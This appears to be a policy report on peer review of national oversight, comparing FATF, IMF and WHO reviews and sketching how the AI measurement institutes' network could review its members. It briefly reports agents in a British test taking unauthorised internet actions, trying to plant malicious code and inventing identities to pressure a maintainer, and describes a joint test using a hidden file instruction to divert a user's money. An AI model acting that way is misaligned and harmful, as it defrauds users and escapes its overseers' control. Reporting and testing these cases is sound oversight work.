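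*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), studied 81 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies, between 2000 and 2017. FATF had listed 28 of them. To deal with selection, Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose what to adjust for from more than 2,800 possible explanations for changes in capital flows, such as American interest rates and credit ratings. To allow for anticipation, they counted the three quarters on either side of the announcement as part of the event.

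"The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows" found that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of quarterly GDP when FATF listed a country. The fall was 4.8% when the comparison covered only one quarter before and after the listing. Outflows rose a few quarters before the announcement, a sign that the listing was anticipated.

A fall of 7.6% seems too large for a warning that bans nothing. Kida and Paetzold point out that only 25% of the developing countries in their data had a larger quarterly decline during the global financial crisis. Listings also made up just 0.7% of their observations, so a few unusual cases could have strongly affected the estimate. They tried to correct for this by adding artificial listings resembling the real ones, or by removing some of the other observations, and still found falls of between 6.3% and 7.5%. These corrections make the estimate less sensitive to the small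 number of listings, but they add no information about how other listed countries would fare.

Lagarda and Verastegui, writing for the Inter-American Development Bank, used data on 86 countries from 2000 to 2024, including 45 that were grey-listed. They made similar adjustments and found that inflows through banks and capital markets fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, though their conclusion gives a range of 0.7% to 2.6%. As shares of annual GDP, these percentages would be about a quarter as large. Over a year, they estimate the total cost at about 1% of GDP, counting both lower inflows and higher outflows.

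They also tested the publication date directly by comparing each country with itself in the four quarters before and after FATF published the listing. This assumes that a country's courts and public finances would not change suddenly in that quarter. Inflows through banks dropped by 1.25% of quarterly GDP at publication, and capital inflows by 1.43%. Measured from the first public announcement, the falls were slightly larger, at 1.55% and 1.60%, which suggests that some investors had acted before publication. As a check, they assigned false listing dates to the countries 500 times. The resulting changes clustered around zero, and the real falls lay far outside that range. All the false dates were in quarters when FATF issued other statements, so the test can't rule out every coincidence.

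When FATF took a country off the list, the country got back only 40% to 70% of what it had lost. Lagarda and Verastegui suggest that banks can end a relationship more quickly than they can rebuild one. The losses were about twice as large in emerging and developing economies as in advanced ones. Rich countries, including most of those with leading AI developers, would therefore have less to fear from a similar list.

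Case-Ruchala and Nance doubt that the lists do widespread financial damage. They reran Morse's analysis of cross-border bank liabilities, mainly deposits and debt securities, from 2010 to 2015. Morse had found a fall of about 15% after listing. The analysis adjusted for inflation, debt and several other factors, and left out any observation missing one of these figures, which reduced the data from 3,288 observations to 656 and the number of listed countries from 47 to 10.

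They then removed the adjustments but kept the same 656 observations, and the fall in bank liabilities was almost unchanged. When they restored the missing countries, the fall shrank to about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. The 15% fall therefore seemed to come from the choice of countries. They also found no clear effect on foreign purchases of shares and bonds, which investors can sell quickly. In later work, they estimated the missing figures statistically and still found no fall in bank liabilities.

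| Study | Listed countries in the data | What the authors measured | Change after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | 10 | Cross-border bank liabilities, 2010–15 | Fall of about 15% |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | 47 | The same | Fall of about 3%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Kida and Paetzold | 28 | Capital inflows, 2000–17 | Fall of 7.6% of quarterly GDP, or 4.8% over a shorter period |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 45 | Bank and capital inflows, 2000–24 | Fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP |

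The studies also define a listing differently. Both working papers that found large falls cover the early 2000s, when FATF named "non-cooperative" countries under a harsher scheme it later abandoned, while Morse's data begin in 2010 under the present system.

The mix of countries does not explain the difference between the two working papers. Among developing countries alone, Lagarda and Verastegui found that capital inflows fell by about 2.5% of quarterly GDP, a third of Kida and Paetzold's 7.6%. Lagarda and Verastegui's results also partly agree with Case-Ruchala and Nance's, since they found no clear fall in bank inflows until they adjusted for conditions such as American interest rates. The effect therefore depends on whether those adjustments are right. Their test of the publication date is better evidence, since a country's long-standing weaknesses can't easily explain a sudden drop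 in that quarter. On balance, a grey listing probably reduces inflows, particularly for poorer countries, but the loss is likely to be well below 7.6% of quarterly GDP.

Governments may respond to the threat even if the actual cost is small. Case-Ruchala and Nance quote a German finance ministry official who insisted that the lists mattered because countries feared financial harm. Asked for an example of such harm, the official replied, "It's simply believed." Bank staff were less impressed. A head of compliance told them about competing lists from the United States, the EU, the UN and the Bank of England, and specialist companies now sell banks information about individual customers, which is more precise than a warning about a whole country.

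A list also needs a respected organisation behind it. Lawfare's reviewer notes that the European Commission tried in 2019 to publish its own list of countries with weak controls and failed. Morse takes this as evidence of FATF's unusual expertise and legitimacy. By then, FATF had spent decades building a standard and a review process, and most of the countries it listed had agreed to both.

Even if the threat works, it may harm people who aren't responsible for the state's failings. Lagarda and Verastegui could not separate legal from illegal transactions in their data, but they conclude that lawful businesses must bear some of the loss, because the channels they studied mainly carry ordinary trade and investment. An exporter, for example, may wait longer for payment because a ministry was slow to write a regulation.

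### Embarrassment and domestic allies

Most peer reviews have nothing like the grey list. They depend on governments not wanting to look bad in front of each other, and researchers usually study this by asking the people involved.

In 2019, the political scientist Valentina Carraro published a comparison of two UN systems for reviewing human rights. In the Universal Periodic Review, governments question one another in public about their records. In the treaty bodies, committees of independent experts examine whether a state is applying a particular treaty. Carraro interviewed and surveyed people who worked with these systems. They generally thought governments were better at putting political pressure on a state, while experts were better at helping it learn what to do. Diplomats and officials may overrate a process they have spent years on, and their opinions cannot show whether police abuse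 fell. But the finding fits the way IRRS and Article IV reports work, since both rely on specialists to give useful advice and have little political pressure behind them.

Outside criticism can also help domestic reformers. In 1998 the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law in England and Wales, proposed replacing the outdated bribery offences, but Parliament did not pass a new Bribery Act until 2010. In the meantime, the OECD's working group on bribery, in which governments review one another's enforcement of an anti-bribery convention, repeatedly criticised Britain, most sharply in 2008. This was not the only pressure for reform, because Britain had also faced a domestic scandal after prosecutors dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia. But the criticism gave ministers another reason to take up a proposal that reformers already had ready.

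It is harder to tell how much governments follow the IMF's advice. The IMF calls its influence on policy "traction", and tends to gauge it by surveying officials and having its staff record which past recommendations a government has adopted. Neither method separates advice that changed a government's mind from advice it already agreed with. A finance minister who wants to cut spending may welcome an IMF report that recommends doing so, and show it to reluctant colleagues. If the report helps persuade them, the review has had a real effect, but staff might record the cut in the same way as one the minister had announced before they arrived.

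Whether states follow the advice is also a poor measure of success if the advice is wrong. If Germany and Canada had copied British and American finance before 2008, as IMF staff suggested, the IMF could have reported that its advice had strong influence, but German and Canadian banks might have entered the crisis in worse shape. FATF and IRRS have the same problem in a milder form, because a country can meet every requirement in a standard that overlooks the main danger.

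### Whether the harm falls

There is very little evidence that reviews reduce the harm they are aimed at. Criminals hide the money they launder, so nobody knows how much they launder in a year, and a rise in prosecutions could mean either more crime or better policing. Lagarda and Verastegui say their results are evidence of pressure on governments and banks, not of less laundering. They also warn that grey-listing may push money out of banks and into channels that are harder for authorities to monitor, such as informal transfers and cryptocurrency. Kida and Paetzold found a small rise in unrecorded flows, but it was far too small to account for the whole fall in inflows. In nuclear safety, serious accidents are so rare that researchers couldn't tell from the accident record whether IRRS missions prevented any.

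COVID-19 was a better test because it reached almost every country within months. In 2016 the World Health Organization started the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review in which foreign experts and national officials score a country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to health emergencies. If the scores measured preparedness well, high-scoring countries should have done better in the pandemic.

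In 2020 Najmul Haider and colleagues compared countries' preparedness scores with how quickly they detected COVID-19 and how many people died, and found no correlation with either. In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators published a larger study in The Lancet, covering 177 countries and territories. After adjusting for factors such as the age of the population, they found no meaningful link between the preparedness scores they examined and infection or death rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another tended to have fewer infections.

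These studies give serious reason for caution about scores, though they are not quite a test of the reviews. Wealthy countries often score well, but they also test more people and record more deaths, which could make their results look worse than they were. A review might also have helped a country do better than it would have without one, even if it still did worse than its neighbours. The more lasting criticism is that the evaluators scored things they could examine in advance, such as laboratories and emergency plans, whereas much depended on whether politicians acted quickly and people followed the rules.

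The best evidence that reviews can reduce harmful behaviour comes from a 2018 study of bribery by foreign companies in Vietnam. In 2010 the OECD's anti-bribery group had begun a new phase of reviews, which concentrated on whether governments were enforcing their bribery laws against their own companies. The political scientists Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky compared companies from countries in the OECD's anti-bribery convention with companies from other countries, before and after that change.

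Managers were unlikely to admit to paying bribes, so the researchers used survey questions that hid each person's answer. Each manager saw a list of activities and said how many their company had done, but not which ones. Only some lists included paying a bribe, so the difference between the average answers gave an estimate of how common bribery was. After the new phase began, companies from the convention's member countries reduced their bribery compared with companies from other countries.

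The study provides stronger evidence than a count of new laws because the researchers measured the misconduct itself, among companies operating in the same country. But it covers only one host country, and the OECD reviews were not the only thing that changed. Britain passed its Bribery Act in the same year, and American prosecutors were pursuing foreign bribery more aggressively. Companies may have been responding to the prosecutors more than to the reviewers.

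The OECD's anti-bribery reviews may have worked by pushing prosecutors to act. The reviewers could not punish a company, but they could embarrass a government whose prosecutors never brought a case, which gave companies a reason to fear prosecution. FATF also relies on people outside the review, namely the banks that decide whether to keep doing business with a country. IRRS and Article IV teams seldom have outsiders who can apply similar pressure. Their advice is most likely to lead to change when the officials who receive it can act on it themselves, or when somebody in the government already wanted to.

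## How the AI institutes' network could run a review

Few officials could assess another government's testing of advanced models, and many of them work for the AI safety institutes in the Network. Its members compare methods for testing models but do not review one another's laws or regulators, which would be a much broader job.

### What the Network does now

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from the name and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Other countries have since founded institutes, including Germany,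 Brazil, Israel and China, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

Members have run three joint tests of AI models, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The February test measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The July test covered agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States.

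Britain led the part of the July test on cyberattacks, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore's team gave two agents tasks in nine languages, using simulated tools to prevent real-world harm. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Two other models and human annotators graded what the agents did, which showed how often the model graders disagreed with people. Seah and colleagues did not name the models, and wrote that test results were not the main focus because agent testing was so new.

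The exercise gave nine governments practice in agreeing on a protocol and grading by the same instructions, both of which a review team would need to do. It did not cover what those governments could have done about a model that failed.

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points about testing that the members agreed on and published in February 2026. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should set a clear objective, report their uncertainty, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They left five questions open, including how much evaluators should reveal when a test concerns dangerous capabilities.

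The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, advises third-party evaluators, who do not work for the developer, on existing tests that software can grade. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, measures of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results. A regulator deciding whether to hold back a model would want all four. The network's members plan to cover agents next, but that would still be guidance on testing models.

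### What the members can order a company to do

The members' institutes have different jobs, and few of them have any power over AI companies.

| Member | Its body in the Network | What the body does | Power over frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry | Tests models that companies agree to share | None |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST | Writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards | None of its own |
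| European Union | AI Office, part of the European Commission | Evaluates general-purpose models | The Commission enforces the EU's AI Act and can fine developers |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Research and evaluation | The Commission's powers apply in France |

Britain's institute is the only well-resourced one, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). A minister told the House of Lords that it had tested more than 30 frontier models by November 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others (Sandle, Reuters, April 2026), but no law requires the companies to share anything.

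The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) describes the institute's work as invaluable but notes that it "is not a regulator". The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, require incident reports and halt a release. In June, a member of the Lords had complained that Anthropic launched two models even though the institute had already found ways around their safeguards. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models before launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

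The American institute's purpose changed when the administration did. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and gave more weight to national security and American competitiveness, according to Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the aims of the renamed institute, CAISI, in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. American demands on developers come from elsewhere in the government. In October 2026 the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

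The EU comes closest to the nuclear model, because the officials who test models work in the same institution as those who enforce the law. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). A review of France's regime would therefore soon extend to EU institutions, as FATF's evaluations of EU countries partly do. The mandates of the other members vary. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* (2024) found that each government could largely decide how its institute should function.

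### Institutes reviewing regulators

In an IRRS mission, nuclear regulators review a nuclear regulator. If AI institutes reviewed AI oversight, people who test models would be reviewing ministries, laws and enforcement agencies. They could judge whether a test was sound, but most have never fined a company, drafted a regulation or defended a decision in court. The host's institute, as a directorate of one ministry, also could not make another ministry answer a questionnaire.

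Institute staff may also be too ready to agree with each other. A visiting team of model testers would probably sympathise with colleagues who want more money and legal access to models, and every report recommending a stronger institute would help the assessors make the same case at home. The recommendation might well be right, but a government would have reason to discount it if nobody on the team had worked for a regulator that managed without such powers, or had found them less useful than expected.

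Dependence on the same few companies is a more serious problem. Wählisch notes that an institute needs a developer's cooperation to test its models, so it could lose future access if it criticises the company too forcefully. A review adds another risk to access, because the government being reviewed may be the company's own. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, reported that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The administration withdrew the request, and access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance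 Approach Needs a Second Act*.

The White House gave the security of American systems as its reason, and there is no sign that it was punishing Britain. Still, a British official drafting a critical report on American oversight would remember those 17 days. IMF economists were gentle with Washington before 2008, even though the United States could not cut off the data they needed to study other countries. An AI institute would have more to lose, because without access to the leading American models it would have little left to test at the frontier.

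A conflict-of-interest rule could help a little. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out conditions for independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. The evaluators' organisations should not belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or accept any reward that depends on their findings. A review body could apply the same conditions to assessors and count access to models as a reward. It could then ask companies to promise in writing that nothing in a review would affect what they share with an assessor's institute. Getting such a promise from a government would be much harder.

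### A possible review, step by step

The hypothetical design below combines parts of the FATF, IRRS and IMF procedures. It assumes that the Network's members have agreed to review each other every two years against some common text.

| Month | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Invitation | The host's government invites a team and agrees the scope |
| 1 to 3 | Self-assessment | The host answers a questionnaire and attaches evidence |
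| 4 | Reading | The team of five studies the answers and asks for what is missing |
| 5 | Visit | The team spends two weeks in the country |
| 6 | Draft | The host receives the full text |
| 7 | Comment | The host and two outside readers respond |
| 8 | Adoption | The other members discuss and adopt the report |
| 20 | Follow-up | The host reports on progress and answers questions |
| 24 | Next invitation | The next review starts with the findings still open |

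The invitation should come from the head of government's office, because whoever sends it must be able to instruct the regulator, the security agencies and the institute to cooperate. The members would fix the order of reviews in advance, so that they would notice if a government failed to send its invitation when its turn came. The review would have to cover everyone with a role in overseeing frontier AI. If a host could limit it to its institute, Britain could receive an excellent report that didn't mention that the institute can't stop a model's release.

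The self-assessment would take three months. IRRS hosts usually need more than nine months, but answers about AI would be out of date by then. The questions would be factual. Who can obtain a model before release, and under what power? Who can order a company to delay? What does the government know about internal deployment? How many people can run a dangerous-capability test without help from the developer? A country with no frontier developer, such as Kenya, would instead answer questions about how it learns of problems with foreign models and whom it would call if an agent broke into a government database.

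The team of five would have two model testers from institutes, a lawyer, a specialist in security incidents, and a leader who had run a regulator in a field such as medicines, aviation or banking. Each would come from a different member. Britain, as coordinator, could choose the teams, but another member would have to do so when Britain was the host.

The visit would begin with the ministries, the regulator and the institute. In the second week the team would meet developers, independent researchers and critics without officials present. The reviewers would learn more from two exercises than from interviews. In the first, the testers would choose one of the institute's past evaluations and ask its staff to rerun part of it on the same model. The members have already agreed that others should be able to repeat an evaluation, so an institute could hardly object in principle, though the developer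 might have to give permission. In the second, the team would give officials an invented incident, such as a company reporting late on a Friday that an agent had escaped from its test environment, and watch who called whom and who had the authority to order a shutdown.

Reviewers should also look at how safely the institute works. In July 2026, agents that Britain's institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. Wählisch credits the institute with disclosing the incident, but notes that the institute had given the agent internet access without actively monitoring it. Visiting testers would be well placed to ask about this, since they run similar tests at home.

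Before leaving, the team would give the host a written summary, as FATF's assessors do. It would send the full draft within a month, and the host would have another month to correct factual errors and dispute the conclusions. Two officials from members not represented on the team would check that the evidence supported the findings.

The other nine members would then discuss the report. As at FATF, they could change a finding only by consensus. The host could attach a reply but not block adoption. Such a report would be new for the Network, whose joint documents so far contain nothing about how well any one member does its job.

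After a year, the host would report on what it had done in response to the review, and the team leader would question its officials by video. A second visit would come with the next full review. A government would have 16 months between the adoption of one report and the invitation to the next review. That is enough time to hire testers or sign an agreement with a regulator, but often not enough to pass a law, so reviewers would have to count a bill before parliament as progress but not as a completed reform.

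### How many assessors it would take

If the Network reviewed each of its ten members every two years, it would run five reviews a year. With five assessors per review, it would have to fill 25 places a year, an average of 2.5 per member. The average would stay the same however many countries joined, since each new member would add one review every two years and have to supply five assessors in that time.

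If each assessor spent two weeks reading, two weeks on the visit and two weeks on the draft and comments, the reviews would take 150 person-weeks a year, or the work of three or four full-time officials. A group of rich governments could easily pay for that. But each team would have two testers, and the few people who can do that job are also in demand for testing new models. Testers would fill ten of the 25 places a year, and some members would struggle to supply their share. Even Australia, a wealthy country, drew on researchers from a national science agency, a university and several smaller organisations for the July 2025 joint test, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

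Britain could fill much of the gap by sending one tester to each of the nine other reviews in a two-year cycle. This would take 27 person-weeks a year, a little over half of one person's time. But a British official would then sit on every team except the one reviewing Britain, and the reports would start to look like the British institute's opinion of everyone else. Members without testers could instead send lawyers and regulators, whom every government has.

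On FATF's six-year cycle, the Network would need to fill only eight or nine places a year and conduct fewer than two reviews, instead of the five reviews otherwise needed. Five reviews a year is close to the output of FATF, which discusses six to nine reports a year and has a permanent secretariat and decades of practice.

The models change too quickly for a six-year cycle. Britain's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 in its first two years. At that rate it would test about 90 between one FATF-style review and the next, about 30 between reviews held every two years, and about ten in the eight months from invitation to adoption. The institute has also found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, match the cyber skills of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A certain hacking ability could therefore be limited to a few companies' models when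 a host invites reviewers, but available in a model anyone can download by the time the host receives the report.

Reviewing every member once a year would take 50 assessors, which is probably too many without a permanent staff like the IMF's. A two-year cycle would work better if reviewers judged how an authority keeps up with new models. They could ask how long it took to test each of the last ten major models, how often it had replaced a test that had become too easy, and whether it had ever changed its advice as a result. The answers would still be useful after those models were out of date.

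### The Network or another host

The best argument for the Network is that its members already work together. They have run three joint tests, and several members use Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri report. Some members have closer bilateral ties. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two countries to share information on frontier AI risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Officials who know each other are more likely to admit to a weakness, and can more easily tell when a colleague is avoiding a question.

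The Network also includes the United States, whose government has rejected global oversight of AI but still sends officials to compare testing methods, partly because the Network requires so little of its members. A government that joined to promote American interests and voluntary standards would have good reason to refuse a review of its laws, and could leave if the others insisted. The Network could lose the technical cooperation it has now if it tried to become a review body.

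The Network could start with a smaller review, in which the institutes examine each other's testing but not their countries' laws. The review would cover how they choose tests, protect companies' secrets and keep agents contained. This would fit the Network's existing purpose and require testers but no lawyers. The July 2026 incident in Britain is an example of what it might catch. But a country could do well in such a review even if it had no power to stop a dangerous release.

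The OECD would be a better host for a review of the whole regime, since its committees already run such reviews in other fields. Ministries are used to answering its questions, and its staff do not need access to anyone's models. But few OECD staff could tell a good capability test from a bad one, and Kenya and Singapore are not members.

A new body could have the membership and powers its founders wanted, including a treaty duty to accept reviews, similar to the reporting duty in the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to secure a global convention on AI safety. A convention could bring in countries outside the Network, including China, but governments would need years to negotiate and ratify one, and a few large states could stop it, as they did the Swiss proposal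 on nuclear safety.

These options can be combined. The OECD could run the timetable, the drafting and the discussion among governments, while the institutes lent the testers. That would keep the Network's technical work out of any dispute over a report, and an assessor from a small institute could have the OECD sign requests for documents. The assessor would still depend on the companies. Two friendly governments could try the method before anyone settles who should host it. Britain and Canada, which are already considering staff exchanges, could each send the other a team to test whether five people can complete a review in two weeks.

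## What an AI regime could be judged against

Before Britain and Canada could review each other, they would have to agree on what their reviewers should look for. FATF assessors work from the 40 Recommendations and IRRS teams from GSR Part 1, and both documents set out what a government must have. Most texts on AI safety instead set out what a company should do. Reviewers could learn from such a text that developers should test their models, but it wouldn't help them decide whether a ministry needs the power to demand the results, how many testers it should employ or who should be able to stop a release.

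A reference standard for AI would have to cover what a regulator must have and what it must achieve. The governments under review would have to accept it, and its wording would have to be precise enough for two review teams to give the same country the same rating. None of the six best-known candidates meets all these conditions.

### Codes written for companies

In 2023 the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. Under the code, companies should look for risks before and after release, publish what their models can and cannot do, and protect the models from theft. The OECD runs a reporting framework in which companies answer a common questionnaire and publish their answers.

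The code has wide support. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts 16 of its 20 jurisdictions among the Friends of the Hiroshima AI Process, a wider group of supporting governments. But the code contains nothing on which to rate a state, and the OECD doesn't grade the companies' answers. Reviewers could still use the completed questionnaires as evidence, for example by asking a regulator to name one claim in them that it had checked.

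The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is much more detailed. Its safety chapter lists risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, including major accidents, loss of human control, and help with making biological or chemical weapons. It also covers human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do without it. Schwab and colleagues found only one other document in their sample that covered this testing, and it came from Britain's AI Security Institute.

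The code has modest legal weight because it binds only the companies that sign it. Signatories can use it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption that they do, and nobody has yet written one for the models the code covers. In 2026 EU lawmakers removed the Commission's power to extend a code to the whole industry. Reviewers could use the safety chapter as a checklist of what a competent authority should be able to examine, but the US government is unlikely to let others judge American regulators by a European text.

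The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, have the advantage of including companies from both the United States and China. Each company promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have already graded the documents companies produced in response on tiered scales. But the grades apply to companies, and no government promised to check whether the companies keep their promises.

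ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, including who is responsible for them and how often managers review the risks. It is the easiest of the six to rate because auditors already certify companies against it. But a certificate shows only that a company has a process for managing risk, and the company could follow it carefully and still release a dangerous model.

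### Texts written for governments

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI, and its duties fall on states. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one body that oversees compliance independently and has the powers, expertise and resources to do so. This is close to what GSR Part 1 requires of nuclear regulators. Parties must also report periodically to a conference of the parties, as states do under the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

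The difficulty with the convention is its subject matter. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its text doesn't mention loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction, though Schwab and colleagues point out that its rules on risk apply to AI systems in general. Parties can also choose how to deal with companies, so reviewers could be judging two parties against quite different duties. Ukraine, for example, declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" towards private entities, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

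Acceptance of the convention is growing slowly. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification in May, and it counted 21 signatories in June. The United States, Canada and Japan helped negotiate the text, but China, India and the countries of Africa did not.

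UNESCO's readiness assessment has the widest potential audience, because it builds on a recommendation on AI ethics that its member states adopted in 2021. Officials, researchers and other groups in a country jointly examine its laws, economy, education and technical capacity. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, the assessment is meant to help the country diagnose its own needs and to inform policy debate. It resembles the self-assessment that an IRRS host completes before the foreign team arrives. It is too broad for reviewing frontier AI oversight, because a country could do well on education and data protection without employing anyone who can test a model.

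### An index of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, an index published in November 2026, assesses how prepared 24 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, are to deal with the risks of frontier AI. That is closer to what a peer review would need. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation best known for its annual summit in Wuzhen. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and the contributors included staff of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, three companies that Chinese rules cover.

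The index has six dimensions, divided into 22 indicators and then into 130 smaller items, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Researchers marked each item yes or no using public documents. Fixed rules turned the answers into one of five tiers, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. The index classes the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

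| Dimension | Share of ratings in the top two tiers | Weakest indicator, and countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | The government's own AI governance, funding and oversight: 7 of 24 |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Registering and auditing AI systems: 6 |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders: 7 |
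| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses: 6 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment: 5 |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models: 5 |

Sixteen of the 24 countries are in the top two tiers for setting AI standards, but only five are in those tiers for controlling how companies deploy AI. This resembles FATF's results, where countries did better on laws than on enforcing them.

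The indicator for incident reporting shows how the tiers work. The researchers looked for an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses, arrangements for passing the information on, published records of how officials handled particular incidents since 2024, and an official response to incidents in public databases.

| Tier | What the researchers must find |
|---|---|
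| S | A channel, a duty, arrangements for passing information on and records of handling, plus either coverage of near misses or a response to incidents in the databases |
| A | A channel, a duty and records of handling |
| B | A channel, a duty or arrangements for passing information on; or both records of handling and a response to incidents in the databases |
| C | Records of handling, or a response to incidents in the databases |
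| D | None of these |

A country with a channel, a legal duty, coverage of near misses and arrangements for sharing information would still get a B if it had never published how it handled a case, the same grade as a country with only a web form. Requiring a published case is a sensible guard against laws that exist only on paper, but it prevents a country that has few incidents, or handles them confidentially, from getting an A. A country that has published its cases also gets the same credit whether its officials answered in an hour or a month.

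Other rules are more generous. For adversarial testing and evaluation, a country reaches tier A if its institutions have published the results of attacks on particular models and of tests on complete systems or agents, even if it has no arrangement for testing models before release. The researchers' sources include developers' own reports on their models, so a government could get an A largely because companies in its territory publish a lot. For independent verification, a country reaches tier B if its national accreditation body covers certification of AI management systems, such as certification to ISO/IEC 42001.

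The index relies on documents and doesn't combine its tiers into a country score or ranking. It includes a warning that failing to find evidence "does not mean that the relevant arrangements do not exist". But missing evidence still lowers the tier, so the index partly measures how much a government publishes. A desk researcher also can't tell whether the people behind a reporting channel would understand a report about an escaped agent.

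The index is still useful because it costs little to repeat, covers governments that would never invite a review team, and lets others check each judgement against a public source. A review team could use the 130 items for its desk review, much as FATF's assessors go through the laws before a visit, and spend its two weeks in the country on what it couldn't learn from the documents.

### Two academic frameworks

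Two frameworks published in August 2026 avoid some of these problems. Prabhakar and colleagues cover eight jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the EU. Schwab and colleagues cover 20, which they chose because none hosts a frontier developer, so both leading AI powers are missing.

Prabhakar and colleagues propose 25 criteria, each divided into questions scored from 1 (no provision) to 5 (a detailed provision with a responsible body and a procedure). The evaluator fixes the list of laws and policies before scoring, so that nobody can add a flattering document later, and cites the provision behind every score. If the evaluator searches properly and finds nothing, the score is 1. If the documents are unavailable or the evaluator can't read them reliably, the question is "not scorable" and doesn't count towards the average. A peer review would also need to distinguish between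 finding no provision and being unable to check, at least until reviewers had asked the government for the missing material.

One of the 25 criteria covers whether the responsible institution has a clear mandate, authority, staff, expertise, stable funding and independence. This is closer to GSR Part 1 than anything in the codes for companies. But it is a small part of the framework, which gives a fifth of its weight to social benefit and innovation. Reviewers of safety oversight would have to leave that part out.

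The framework is also untested, as Prabhakar and colleagues haven't scored the eight jurisdictions. They illustrate the method with one question, on legal force, where the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get 5 and Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance would get 2. Unlike FATF's effectiveness ratings, the framework's "effectiveness and feasibility" category covers only how well a policy is designed.

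Schwab and colleagues applied their method to laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They read these clause by clause and recorded who had to do what, and with what legal force, in risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. They recorded a provision as absent only after a full search, and asked outside experts to check the findings for each jurisdiction. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law.

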